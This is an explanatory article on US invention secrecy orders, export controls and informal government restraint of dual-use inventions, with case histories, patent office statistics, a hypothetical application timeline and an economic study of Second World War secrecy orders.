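# State secrecy orders and control over privately disclosed dual-use inventions

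## What it means for a state to control an invention it has been told about

The United States government can forbid a private inventor to speak about his invention once he has applied for a patent on it. James Geer, an Alabaman who owned a ten-person software company and had no ties to the military, filed an application on 7 April 2000 for a way of tracking stealth aircraft. The Air Force wanted the idea kept secret, and the following August the patent office sent him a letter declaring it a national secret. According to FA Magazine's *Congratulations, Your Genius Patent Is Now a Military Secret*, he was delighted at first because he expected the government to pay him for a licence, but it paid nothing, and he could not offer the idea to anyone else.

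The letter was a secrecy order, which forbids disclosure of an invention in a patent application and withholds the patent. Most official secrets begin inside the government, but this one began as something Geer tinkered with in the evenings. Congress gave the patent office permanent power to issue these orders in the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. Officials have since used that power and others against privately developed cryptography (the science of codes and ciphers) and, in June 2026, applied export law to AI models. When a House subcommittee took up the matter in 1980, its chairman, Richardson Preyer, described the issue as the government's ability to classify, restrict or claim ownership of data that private people had generated. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1981) opens with his statement.

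His idea was also a dual-use invention, one with both civilian and military or intelligence uses. The patent he eventually received, *Method and apparatus for the detection of objects* (Geer, 2011), covers a way of detecting objects in general from the pattern in which they weaken electromagnetic waves. Schulz's *Government Secrecy Orders on Patents Keep Lid on Inventions* lists traffic tracking on "smarter" highways and new kinds of communications among its possible uses. The same article describes the case of Robert Gold, who worked out a form of wireless communication with less interference and greater security. Both telephone users and anyone running covert military communications might want that. The ban on Gold's invention therefore kept it from ordinary customers, whom a ban on a pure weapon would affect little. The people who decide on a ban are mostly in a position to see only the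 military side, which is why the historian Alex Wellerstein told Schulz that he would like people with business experience to look at the applications as well.

### Four ways to restrain an inventor

Secrecy orders, classification, export controls and the informal requests that officials often make first differ in whom they bind and what they forbid, though they are easily confused.

A secrecy order binds more people than the patent applicant. With his *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock*, Bremer (1978) enclosed a copy of one issued on an application from the University of Wisconsin's patent foundation. It applied to the applicant, his heirs, and all his assignees, attorneys and agents. They could not disclose the invention to anyone, including their own employees, who had not known of it before the date of the order. If they had already told an American, they had to warn him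 of the order and its penalties. If they had told a foreigner, they had to keep the order from him and report his name and address to the Commissioner of Patents. An accompanying permit let them discuss the invention with federal officials with a duty in the matter, and with the minimum number of people "of known loyalty and discretion" who were helping to develop it for the government. Breach could bring a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The order ended with a disclaimer that it did not indicate that the government meant to use the invention or that the invention had any value. Such a disclaimer is meant to discourage hopes like those Geer had at first.

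In the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, Congress separated inventions in which the government has a property interest from those in which it has none. Secrecy orders on privately made inventions with no such interest, including Geer's, are called John Doe orders. Gold's case was less clear because federal money had sponsored his research and the government kept a right to use the result, although it had also granted him a share of the patent rights. The test for a private invention is whether, in a defence agency's opinion, disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security". An order lasts a year at a time, and the agency can have it renewed.

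Classification is the government's marking of information as secret. It binds officials, contractors and others who have accepted the duties that come with access to such material. Under President Obama's executive order on classification, an official may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, or had it produced. An idea held by a private citizen with no government contract fails that test. Nuclear weapons data is the large exception, because US law treats it as secret from its creation, whoever creates it, under the name Restricted Data. Secrecy orders rest on a different authority, which can reach an idea that the government has no claim to own. For the inventor, a secrecy order can still feel much the same as classification, depending on its severity. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*, the mildest orders forbid only export,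 and the harshest require secure storage and total silence, as for classified papers.

Export controls restrict the movement of goods and knowledge across borders and between nationalities. Where the rules require a licence, whoever sends the goods or releases the knowledge must have one. Under *Export*, a regulation of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), releasing technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export, usually called a deemed export. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, US citizens, permanent residents and certain protected persons, such as refugees, do not count as foreign for this purpose, so a company may in principle share a controlled technology freely with an all-American staff and customer base. Export classification is the official decision on which export list a product or piece of information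 falls under, and so which licence it needs. It is unrelated to classifying information as secret.

Most export rules apply to everyone who handles a listed item, but the Commerce Department can also send a single company an "is-informed" letter, which says that the company now needs a licence for stated exports. On 12 June 2026 the department sent one to the AI developer Anthropic. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, reports that the letter required a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could have access to the company's newest models. Anthropic said that it could not separate foreign from American users at short notice and switched the models off for everybody. An export control can therefore amount to a domestic ban when a company has no practical way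 to tell foreign users from domestic ones.

An informal request is not legally binding, and it can ask for anything, such as a delay, a deletion or a smaller group of customers. Its force depends on what the agency could do next. In the late 1970s the National Security Agency, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, took an interest in an inexpensive voice scrambler that four private inventors had built. Time reported that the agency offered them research contracts and then consultancies, and that after they refused both, the patent office turned down their application because of the agency. Accepting would also have changed their legal position, because work done under a government contract is information produced for the government and can therefore be classified. In a gentler case in June 2026, a second AI developer, at the government's request, released its new models first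 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Mondaq does not report any order behind the request.

### How the government finds out

Geer filed his application to get a patent, not to inform the Air Force. A patent application must include a written description of the invention, which patent office staff screen for military interest. An exporter applying for a licence likewise has to describe the product in order to sell it. In both cases the state learns about the invention because the applicant wants something else, and he can avoid disclosing it only by giving up the patent or the export sale. An inventor who keeps his idea as a trade secret is not subject to the Invention Secrecy Act, but he also gets no patent.

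An inventor who approaches the government voluntarily, by contrast, chooses when to do so, which agency to tell and how much to disclose. He may hope for a contract, want advice on whether the invention is safe to publish, or be worried about it. Voluntary disclosure includes prepublication review, in which a researcher shows a paper to an agency before publication so that the agency can ask for changes. It also includes confidential capability reports, in which an AI developer privately tells a government what a model can do, including through any access it gives officials for testing.

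The state can also hear about an invention from a third party, such as a competitor, a customer or an outside researcher. The inventor then controls neither the timing nor the description, and may learn of the report only when officials call. Anthropic's letter followed such a report. According to Mondaq's account of the press reports, another US company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way round the safeguards on one of the models.

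One episode can involve more than one of these routes, and some routes are much better documented than others. The patent office counts applications, so we can say how many led to a secrecy order. Nobody keeps such a count of voluntary approaches. An inventor whom an agency silenced has a grievance and perhaps a lawyer, so his case is more likely to be recorded than that of an inventor who told an agency about his work and heard nothing more. Case histories of voluntary disclosure therefore probably overrepresent those that ended in control.

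### Whether telling is the cause

The claim that disclosure triggers control means that a government restricts an invention because its maker revealed it. A sequence of events cannot establish this. Geer filed and an order followed, but whether the filing caused the order also depends on what the same government would have done if it had learned of the invention later, from a journal, a sales brochure or somebody else. If it would have imposed the same restriction anyway, the disclosure affected only the date. If it would have been too late to act, the disclosure caused the restriction. A government surprised by a finished product might also have reacted more harshly than one that had had warning, though inventors with a grievance seldom raise this possibility.

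Rene Tegtmeyer, the assistant commissioner for patents, gave Preyer's subcommittee figures for fiscal 1979, which appear in the hearings of the House Committee on Government Operations. His office received 107,409 applications that year, made 4,829 of them available to the defence agencies, and issued 243 secrecy orders. Of the 243 applications placed under orders, 200 carried classification markings when they arrived, so the government already held the information as secret and the filing can hardly have alerted it. The other 43 orders covered unmarked applications, about one for every 2,500 filings and fewer than one for every hundred that the agencies could inspect. Disclosure on its own therefore very rarely brought control. This low rate does not refute the causal claim, however, because nearly all of those filings were of no military interest. An inventor whose work does interest the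 military is more likely to receive an order, but how much more likely cannot be calculated from these totals.

At least for secrecy orders, the evidence suggests that an agency loses an option if it learns of an invention only after the content is public, because an order then has little left to protect. Tegtmeyer said that 15 orders had been withdrawn in the same year on information from his own office, without a petition from the applicant. As an example of such information, he said that the technical content had already appeared in print. Bremer likewise thought that prior publication was probably the most common ground for asking an agency to lift an order.

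Secrecy orders legally depend on disclosure to the government, but the other instruments do not. A secrecy order requires a patent application. If Geer had published his idea in a magazine without filing, the Air Force would have had no application to seal. Export rules apply whether or not anyone has told the government anything. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, exporters start by determining for themselves whether an item or activity is subject to the rules. Disclosure may draw officials' attention to a product and prompt them to use an export power they already had, but that is a weaker kind of cause and much harder to prove.

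Learning about an invention after its release can still be useful to the state. A published formula cannot be recalled, but an AI model that runs on its developer's own computers can be switched off after release, and Anthropic's letter came three days after the public launch of one of the models it covered. Keeping quiet until launch therefore protects the developer of such a product less than it would have protected a cryptographer who had already mailed a paper.

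It is hard to tell whether disclosing an invention to the government leads to restrictions, because people disclose inventions that look dangerous or militarily valuable, and the government restricts inventions for the same reasons. Disclosure and restriction would therefore be correlated even if disclosure had no effect. Conduct after the disclosure also matters. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports a senior official's view that the company brought the controls on itself by the way it reacted to officials' concerns. The official had an interest in saying so, but this is still a serious alternative to the explanation that the disclosure itself led to the controls.

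No single case can supply the missing comparison, but cases can be compared by asking the same four questions of each: what the inventor disclosed and why, which power the government used, how long control lasted, and what the inventor and others did next. Geer disclosed a detection method because he wanted a patent. The government controlled it with a secrecy order for eight years according to Schulz, or about a decade according to FA Magazine, and Geer received the patent on 31 May 2011. The invention had no commercial success. Geer blames the lost years, but he was a hobbyist with a small software firm and might well have failed to sell an anti-stealth system anyway. He kept inventing, and in 2016 he applied for a patent on tracking drones near airports, this time leaving out the word "stealth" in the hope that the Air Force would leave him alone.

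That last detail may be the most important of the four answers. If control leads inventors to describe their work more blandly, or to stop describing it, each order reduces what the state learns later. A short restriction gives people less reason to change their habits. Gold's order lasted five years, and by the end he thought his commercial opportunity had gone. The controls on Anthropic's models were lifted on 30 June 2026, after 18 days, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

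AI developers now face a sharper form of the inventor's choice about whether to disclose. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary review for the most capable systems, which it calls covered frontier models, and officials can learn what such a model can do before release only if the developer tells them or lets them test it. Anthropic had done so. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test the public model and had approved its deployment before the letter arrived (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, The Straits Times, 2026). A rival could conclude that cooperation gives no protection, or that the trouble came from the outside report and had nothing to do with cooperation. The first conclusion, unlike the second, gives a developer reason to report late, vaguely or not at all, which would leave the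 government dependent on competitors and accidents to learn what the models can do.

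## How a secrecy order works under the Invention Secrecy Act

A patent application must describe an invention fully enough for a skilled person to make and use it, and the patent office ordinarily publishes that description. During both world wars, the United States kept applications secret if they might have helped an enemy. Congress made this power permanent in 1951, when the peace treaty with Japan was about to end the remaining World War II orders and open those applications to the public. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, a 2026 law review article by Nestor, recounts this history. The rules are now in sections 181 to 188 of Title 35 of the U.S. Code, and the patent office's regulations on procedure are in Part 5 of Title 37 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

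### From the filing to the order

Designated staff screen incoming applications for sensitive material. The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Manual of Patent Examining Procedure* (2023) also requires all other examiners to watch for obviously sensitive material, including anything an applicant adds by amendment, and to report it to a unit called Licensing and Review. No application can become a patent until the unit has cleared it.

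If a private application looks sensitive, the patent office shows it to the defence agencies. *Administration of the Invention Secrecy Act in the Patent and Trademark Office* (1991) describes about 50 examiners with security clearances who kept the originals in the building and sent out microfiche copies. Today the Defense Technology Security Administration, a Pentagon agency, circulates applications electronically to the armed services, collects their answers and returns one recommendation for the Department of Defense, according to its *Patent Security Reviews*. The Department of Energy also reviews applications, and the president can add other agencies, as he did with the Department of Homeland Security in 2003. Under the U.S. Code, everyone who sees an application at this stage must sign a dated acknowledgment, which stays in the file.

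Congress set two thresholds for private inventions. The patent office refers an application if disclosure "might" be detrimental to the national security, but an order follows only if an agency concludes that disclosure "would be" detrimental. Where the government has a property interest in the invention, "might" is enough for an order, and the interested agency makes that judgement without waiting for a referral. Sections 181 to 188 do not define "detrimental" or "national security", and each test depends on an official's opinion.

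Once an agency has formed that opinion, the Commissioner of Patents must issue the order and cannot lift it until the agency agrees. In a 1980 report, a U.S. House committee wrote that the patent office "waits table for invention secrecy". The office could try to talk an agency out of an order by pointing out that somebody had already published the invention, but it could do little else.

Agencies have made the vague standard more specific by borrowing from other rules. According to the 1991 account, a reviewer first asked whether the material was "classifiable", meaning that it would meet a security guideline for classified information. If it was, an order had to follow at once. A private idea could therefore be put under an order because it resembled something officials would have classified.

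Material that was not classifiable could also receive an order if it concerned militarily critical or space technology under export control. The Defense Department may withhold such data only if the data is in its possession or under its control, and it counts patent applications as under its control because Congress gave it authority to review them. If the inventor had not filed, the same drawings would be subject only to the export rules. For these inventions, filing therefore alerts officials and also gives them a power to withhold that they would otherwise lack.

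### Three types of order

USPTO's *Secrecy Orders* (2022) describes three types of order, which differ in how much ordinary business they allow. A Type I order covers the unclassified but export-controlled technology just described. It is meant to prevent unlawful export while otherwise allowing the widest possible use of the data, and the 1991 account adds that it expressly permits disclosure for legitimate business purposes. A manufacturer can still discuss the invention with American suppliers and customers.

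A Type II order applies to classified or classifiable material whose owner has a security agreement with the Defense Department, as most defence contractors do. Because the owner already has approved storage and cleared staff, the order only states a classification level and requires the owner to follow the contractor rules.

Type III is the general order. Agencies outside the Defense Department use it, and it also covers classifiable material held by someone without a security agreement. The holder may not disclose the invention to anyone without the Commissioner's written consent, although the patent office often attaches a permit that relaxes this restriction. An independent inventor and a defence contractor could receive different orders for the same invention. The inventor's order would be worded more restrictively because the contractor already has arrangements for keeping secrets.

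All three types of order cover the subject matter of the invention, however the inventor might disclose it. Disclosing it in a lecture or sales brochure can therefore violate an order, just as publishing it in a patent can. The order also covers any other patent application that contains a significant part of the same material.

### What the screeners look for

The screeners decide what might be detrimental using a list that the armed services draw up for them. The Armed Services Patent Advisory Board's *Patent Security Category Review List* (1971) is the latest edition that the public can read in full. Most of it is plainly military, with groups for explosives, missiles, fire control and mine detection. Each item is marked with the initials of the agencies that want to see it, so the screeners can also use the list to route applications.

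Some entries on the list extend well into civilian technology. Nestor points to inflatable boats and rafts, and to weapons systems with any component that would bring about a "unique result". The Federation of American Scientists (2010), describing the list after the researcher Michael Ravnitzky obtained it, noted that solar photovoltaic generators were subject to review if they were more than 20 per cent efficient. Ordinary rooftop panels now exceed that efficiency.

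The National Security Agency's entry is among the broadest. It covers cryptography for typewriters, computers, voice, facsimile and television, along with secret inks and every system for generating "pseudo random digits". It also covers signalling systems designed mainly to resist natural interference, if they also prevent interception. Gold's wireless invention, which reduced interference and improved security, fits that description closely. A civilian purpose does not exempt an invention from this entry, because the criterion is its effect on eavesdroppers.

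Elsewhere, the compilers tried to leave civilian work alone. The group on locating objects excludes devices that merely indicate that something is present, "such as traffic detectors and counters". That line is hard to apply to a general technique such as Geer's detection method, which could be used both to track traffic and to find stealth aircraft. The Navy also said it had no interest in "mere incremental steps forward" in certain fuzes.

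The 1971 list, with five pages of revisions, was still the current edition twenty years later. A 2009 edition exists, but the government blacked out almost everything except the group names before releasing it. Nestor found that those names match the ones from 1971. An applicant today can therefore learn that "Vehicles" and "Power Supply" are sensitive headings, but not which vehicles or power supplies they cover. The standard application form has a box for secrecy orders and cites a regulation, but the regulation does not explain what sort of invention could be subject to an order either.

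Britain gives inventors more warning than the United States does. Section 22 of the UK Patents Act 1977 allows the British patent office to restrict publication on grounds of national security or public safety, and in 2008 the office released its list of relevant technology with few redactions. The entries range from amphibious equipment to the protection of microwave receivers against intense radiation. Japan, whose system came into force in 2024 under its Economic Security Promotion Act, also names the covered fields in a public cabinet order. Nestor argues that the British list casts doubt on the American redactions, since the two countries exchange secret applications and presumably have similar concerns. The usual reply is the "mosaic theory", which holds that an adversary can assemble harmless fragments into something damaging. This is a reason for caution about the most specific entries,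 but it explains less well why the United States needs to withhold whole pages of subjects when Britain can publish its list.

In April 2012 the patent office sought public comment on a much larger extension, under which the government would also identify and withhold applications whose publication would harm the nation's "economic security". According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, the request also invited suggestions for changing the existing national-security review. The proposal would have required a different kind of judgement, because a defence agency can at least compare an invention with known weapons and countermeasures, whereas almost any valuable patent could help a foreign competitor. Congress has not adopted the idea, and section 181 still refers only to national security.

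### Filing in another country

An inventor cannot avoid the review by filing an American invention abroad first. According to USPTO's *Foreign Filing Licenses* (2022), anyone who made an invention in the United States needs a licence to file abroad until six months after filing at home. An inventor who has not filed at home needs a licence no matter how long he waits, and must send the USPTO a copy of what he intends to file. The government therefore sees the description whether or not he files at home first.

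Most applicants barely notice this rule, because a domestic filing automatically counts as a request for a licence and the filing receipt shows whether the office has granted one. Some people want to file abroad first. PolicyRisk's *USPTO Seeks Comments on Updating Patent Secrecy and Export License Forms* (2025) reports the office's estimate that people with no matching American application file 6,342 expedited petitions a year, at a full fee of $235 each.

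Someone who files abroad without a licence loses the right to an American patent on the invention, and a wilful violation carries the same criminal penalty as breaking a secrecy order. The office can grant a licence retroactively to a person who filed in error, provided the secrecy rules did not cover the invention. A licence also lets its holder send the technical data needed for the foreign application without separate approval under the State or Commerce Department's export rules.

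Once a secrecy order is in force, an inventor can no longer file abroad just by waiting six months. Filing abroad requires specific consent, which a Type I order gives for named countries. The United States has reciprocal agreements with 18 countries, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Germany. It has none with the European Patent Office, so an applicant must file separately in each European country covered. Under a NATO agreement, the secrecy obligation still applies when the application is sent abroad, and the receiving country can impose an automatic secrecy order of its own.

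### One application from filing to third renewal

Suppose an engineer in Ohio with no government contract or security clearance invents a radio that hides its signal in background noise. She hopes to sell it to farmers whose field sensors interfere with one another. The dates below are hypothetical, but the rules come from the Act and the regulations.

She files her application on 2 March 2022. No secrecy order applies yet, so the Act lets her describe the radio to anyone, although export rules may limit what she tells foreigners. She may not file abroad before 2 September without a licence. Her filing receipt arrives without a licence, which may be her only hint that someone is examining the application more closely. In May she explains the design to an investor in Columbus, who is an American citizen, and to a professor in Toronto.

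**15 August 2022.** A Type III order arrives. Under the rules in Bremer's copy of an order, she must warn the investor about it and report the professor to the patent office without telling him. She may keep building radios in her workshop, because the Act forbids disclosure but not private use. Selling one is risky, since a customer could take it apart. She cannot explain the design to a new employee, publish it or file it abroad, and she must store her papers securely. The patent office converts its file to paper and removes the images from its electronic system.

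In October 2022, she petitions the Commissioner to rescind the order. She can do this by letter, but she must state any facts that make secrecy futile, attach copies of earlier publications, and say whether the work was done under a government contract. She encloses a 2019 article that describes a similar technique. She could also have approached the agency informally and offered to cut the sensitive passages, which sometimes works if the remaining text is still enough for a reader to make the invention.

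On 10 January 2023, the office denies the Ohio engineer's petition. She has sixty days, until 11 March, to appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, and both she and the agency will receive notice of a hearing. Section 181 sets no criteria for the Secretary's decision. Nestor thinks applicants seldom have much chance of getting an order lifted, because they may not know what made their invention sensitive. The engineer can argue from the 2019 article, but nobody has explained the military concern to her, so she cannot rebut it.

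On **15 August 2023**, the order reaches its one-year limit, and the agency has it renewed. The agency must first make an "affirmative determination" that the national interest still requires secrecy. The patent office notifies her of the renewal, which does not change her duties.

In November 2023, the examiner, who has continued to review the application under the order, finds the radio patentable. Instead of the usual notice of allowance, the inventor and the agency receive a notice that suspends the application until the order ends. If the examiner had issued a final rejection, the inventor would have had to appeal to prevent the application from being abandoned, and the appeal would not have been heard until the order ended.

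The November notice also allows her to seek compensation under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*. She can now ask the agency to pay for damage the order has caused and for any use the government has made of the invention. If the two sides cannot agree on a settlement, the agency may award up to 75 per cent of the sum it considers just, and she may sue for the rest. If she makes no claim now, she can still sue once a patent has issued. The statute puts the inventor at a disadvantage in such suits, because she must prove lost sales of a product she was never allowed to show to buyers.

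On 15 August 2024, after the second renewal, she finds a manufacturer in Denver whose engineers hold security clearances. She petitions for a permit to show them the design, giving her purpose and the details of their clearances. The Commissioner can grant the permit only if the agency agrees.

On 15 August 2025, the patent office renews the secrecy order for the third time. The application has been ready for a patent for 21 months, and the inventor's legal position is no stronger than it was at the first renewal. The Act sets no limit on the number of renewals. If the agency drops its objection to disclosure, the patent office will ordinarily send the notice of allowance, and the patent can issue.

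At any of these dates after August 2022, careless talk could lead the patent office to hold her invention abandoned. The office needs to establish only that someone, such as a person to whom she assigned her rights, disclosed the invention in violation of the order. Criminal punishment requires more, namely that the person knew of the order and wilfully broke it. Abandonment takes effect from the date of the violation and forfeits every claim against the government based on the invention.

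The yearly renewal requirement depends on whether the country is at war or under a national emergency. Under section 181, an order in force during a war lasts until a year after the fighting ends, and one in force during a national emergency declared by the president lasts until six months after the emergency ends. Presidents have kept one emergency or another in force for decades, mostly to support sanctions, but the patent office's guidance describes only the yearly cycle.

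### Inventions that escape

The Ohio engineer could have stayed outside the Act by keeping her design a trade secret, but customers could have learned it by opening the radio. Trade secrecy is an easier choice for the owner of a manufacturing process that never leaves the factory. Whether an invention falls under the Act therefore depends partly on how much its owner needs a patent, which has little to do with how dangerous the invention is.

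The director of the National Security Agency acknowledged in 1979 that an inventor who published in an academic journal instead of applying for a patent would have faced no secrecy order. Under American law, an inventor who publishes first can generally still obtain a patent by filing within a year of the disclosure.

Nestor argues that the America Invents Act widened this gap. Since 2013, it has given priority to the first inventor to file rather than the first to invent. As she reads it, the new law excuses more kinds of disclosure in the year before filing, including public use and sale abroad and anything "otherwise available to the public". It also protects an inventor who discloses early against rivals who later disclose the same thing independently. An inventor who fears that a rival will publish first therefore has a reason to disclose before filing. Foreign adversaries, from whom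 the Invention Secrecy Act is meant to keep sensitive inventions secret, can then read the disclosure.

Nestor's point about foreign sales is open to doubt. The old law counted public use or sale against a patent only if it happened in the United States, so an inventor who sold abroad needed no exception. Her argument about early publication is stronger. Under the old system, inventors could often overcome a rival's later publication by proving that they had made the invention first, whereas now they can do so by disclosing it early themselves. Her case still rests on incentives, and she gives no count of sensitive inventions that became public this way. She also concedes that well-advised inventors who want foreign patents usually stay silent until they file, because many countries have stricter rules on prior disclosure.

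Nestor opposes abolishing the grace period for everyone, which would hurt a very large number of inventors because of a few secrecy orders a year. A narrower rule would remove it only for inventions that could come under an order. She would accept that rule only if the government published a usable version of the category list, since it would be unfair for an inventor to lose a patent for discussing a subject without any way of knowing it was sensitive.

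Another exception is inventions made abroad, which the patent office does not refer to the defence agencies. In 1991 it treated an invention as foreign only if every inventor was foreign, and it referred nuclear inventions wherever they came from.

Congress also barred inventors from withholding nuclear inventions from the government as trade secrets. According to the 1991 account, the Atomic Energy Act requires anyone who makes an invention useful in producing atomic energy or special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) to send the government a complete description within 180 days of realising its use, unless a patent application already contains one. The duty applies to private inventors even if they do not want a patent, and breaching it can bring penalties.

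## How often orders are issued, and what they did to later invention

The patent office counts the secrecy orders it imposes and lifts each year. Steven Aftergood, who tracks government secrecy, published its figures for fiscal 2020 to 2024 in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The office released earlier figures under the Freedom of Information Act. The first two rows below come from Federation of American Scientists (2015, 2016). The John Doe column counts only new orders.

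| Fiscal year | In effect at year's end | New | Rescinded | John Doe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 5,579 | 95 | 36 | 15 |
| 2016 | 5,680 | 121 | 20 | – |
| 2017 | 5,784 | 132 | 28 | 39 |
| 2018 | 5,792 | 85 | 77 | 43 |
| 2019 | 5,878 | – | – | – |
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |
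| 2025 (unofficial) | 6,543 | 102 | 30 | 18 |

A dash marks a missing figure, and the 2019 total was calculated by subtraction from the 2020 figures. The 2025 row has weaker sources than the rest. Its total and John Doe figure come from a podcast, *Your patent sucks*, and the other two figures come from an anonymous web page, *National Security and the Suppression of Invention*, which is dated 2024 even though it describes 2025. The numbers are consistent with the official series (6,471 + 102 − 30 = 6,543), but they still need checking against the patent office's own release.

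Secrecy orders are rare. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) reports 1,171 orders and 5.8 million applications between 2005 and 2015, about one order per 5,000 applications. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners' Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) gives a lower rate of about 50 in 600,000 a year, or one in 12,000. That figure appears in an account of a lawsuit in which a former Commissioner of Patents described secrecy work as a minor part of the office's job, involving a few dozen of some 10,000 employees. The lower rate roughly fits fiscal 2020 and 2021, but in fiscal 2024 there were 356 new orders, a rate nearer one in 1,700.

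The Navy sponsored 168 of those 356 orders, up from 55 the year before, and the Air Force sponsored 113, up from 43. The published table does not explain the surge. It also lists no John Doe orders for that year and only one for fiscal 2022, although the years on either side of 2022 had 25 or more. Such swings could as easily come from a change in how the office sorts applicants as from a change in what inventors file.

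In the eight years for which the office's count of John Doe orders is available, 173 of the 986 new orders, or about 22 a year, covered private inventions. Most of the others covered work that the government had supported. A little over half of the new orders issued between fiscal 2020 and 2024 were Type I, the mildest kind. The number of citizens silenced is therefore smaller than the 6,471 orders in force in 2024.

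The government seldom lifts a secrecy order once it has imposed one. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it lifted 28 orders in fiscal 2017, about 0.5 per cent of the 5,680 in force at the start of the year, and 77 in fiscal 2018, or 1.3 per cent. But the number of orders in force fell from 5,540 in fiscal 1994 (Federation of American Scientists, 2013) to 4,942 in fiscal 2006 (Federation of American Scientists, *Invention Secrecy Up Slightly*, 2007), so agencies must have lifted more orders than they imposed over that period.

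These figures do not show what the inventions are. Most seem to have military uses, as the Federation of American Scientists (2018) noted, but outsiders cannot check because the current category list is redacted. The figures also omit inventions for which nobody filed a patent application. If thirty inventors a year decided not to file for fear of an order, the number of orders would fall and the system would seem less restrictive than before.

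### The wartime orders

To measure how secrecy affects invention, a researcher needs many secrecy orders that ended for reasons unrelated to the inventions themselves. Gross, an economist at Duke University, studied orders from the Second World War, which met both conditions.

On 1 July 1940 Congress revived a First World War programme by passing Public Law 700, which let the patent office order secrecy for any application whose disclosure might harm "the public safety or defense". At first, an inventor who disclosed an invention under order risked only losing the patent. A year later Congress added fines and prison, and banned Americans from filing abroad without consent. Orders had no expiry date and inventors could not appeal them until Congress changed both rules in the 1951 Act.

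Examiners in the patent office's 65 divisions forwarded anything that seemed to bear on national defence. Staff from four agencies then reviewed it: the War Department, the War Production Board, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which ran the government's wartime research contracts, and the Petroleum Administration for War. One agency's recommendation was enough to impose an order, but all four had to agree before the office lifted it. A War Production Board reviewer said he considered whether the invention bore directly on the war effort and whether the information could be useful to the enemy. An official wrote in 1945 that the natural tendency was to play safe and leave an order in place.

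The office issued about 11,200 orders, roughly one for every 25 patent applications, but the rate was much higher in some fields. In the peak year for each class, orders covered 71 per cent of applications in cryptography, 62 per cent in synthetic resins and rubber, and 61 per cent in radar. The modern average of one in 5,000 may also hide very high rates in a few fields.

Some firms found the rules impossible to satisfy. National Cash Register risked losing its British patent rights unless it pursued an application in Britain, which the American secrecy order forbade. Vannevar Bush, who directed the OSRD, reported that its contractors feared foreign companies would reach world markets first.

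On 30 August 1945, Commissioner of Patents Casper Ooms issued a General Rescinding Order that ended nearly all secrecy orders on 30 November. Agencies had 90 days to ask for exceptions. Fewer than 800 orders were still in force at the end of the year, most of them on nuclear inventions. Because most orders ended on the same day, how long an application stayed secret depended mainly on when it was filed. An application from the summer of 1940 could have been secret for more than five years, while one from June 1945 was secret for about five months at most.

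Gross began with nearly 2.5 million patents granted between 1920 and 1979. In the archives of three wartime agencies, he found the serial numbers of 8,475 applications that had been under secrecy orders, about three-quarters of the total. Of these, 6,353 had become patents by 1979. He left out the Manhattan Project's patents because the mass rescission did not cover them. The archives also held about 19,000 applications that reviewers had examined and released, of which 13,131 became patents. These are a better comparison than patents in general, since someone in the patent office had considered each one sensitive enough to refer. Orders missing from the archives probably do little harm to the results, because they cause some secret patents to be counted as open, which makes the two groups look more alike than they were.

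The first effect of secrecy orders was to delay patents. Secret applications filed in 1940 took 2.5 years longer to become patents than others of the same year and technical class, at a time when the average wait was 2.3 years. The extra delay was 1.3 years for applications filed in 1942 and too small to distinguish from zero for those filed in 1944 and 1945. Applications that reviewers examined and released had no comparable delay, so the review itself did not cause it.

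### Firms that left the field

Gross asked whether a firm kept patenting in a field after many of its wartime applications there had been sealed. For each patent owner and each broad field, he recorded whether the owner filed at least one patent in each of five periods, two before the war and three after it. He then estimated how the chance of filing changed with the share of the owner's wartime applications in that field that officials had sealed. Because he compared each owner with its own past, lasting differences between owners, such as those between Bell Labs and a small toolmaker, do not affect the estimate. He included only owners with at least one pre-war patent in the field and at least one order.

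The table shows the estimated difference relative to 1930–34, in percentage points, between an owner whose wartime applications in a field were all made secret and one who had almost none made secret. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5 per cent level.

| Patent owners | 1935–39 | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | +17 | −27* | −30* | −25* |
| Without an OSRD contract | +9 | −40* | −38* | −26* |
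| OSRD contractors | +18 | +12 | +9 | +3 |
| Fewer than 20 pre-war patents | −27 | −67* | −65* | −40* |
| Larger owners | +13 | −22 | −18 | −18 |

Heavily affected owners were much less likely to return to the field, and the gap persisted 15 years after the war. It appeared only among owners without a government research contract and was clearest for small ones. A contractor still had a customer for a secret invention, while a small firm without a contract could neither sell its invention nor explain it to anyone. When Gross grouped owners by the share of their applications under orders, the losses were clearest for those with more than three-quarters.

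The estimate for small owners probably overstates the effect of secrecy orders. A firm that filed one application during the war and had it sealed has a secrecy rate of 100 per cent, while a firm with fifty applications and one order has a rate of 2 per cent. Firms with high rates may therefore be those that were already filing little, and some of them may have been leaving the field anyway. The pre-war column gives weak support for this, since small owners who later had high secrecy rates were already 27 points less likely to file in 1935–39, although chance could explain that gap.

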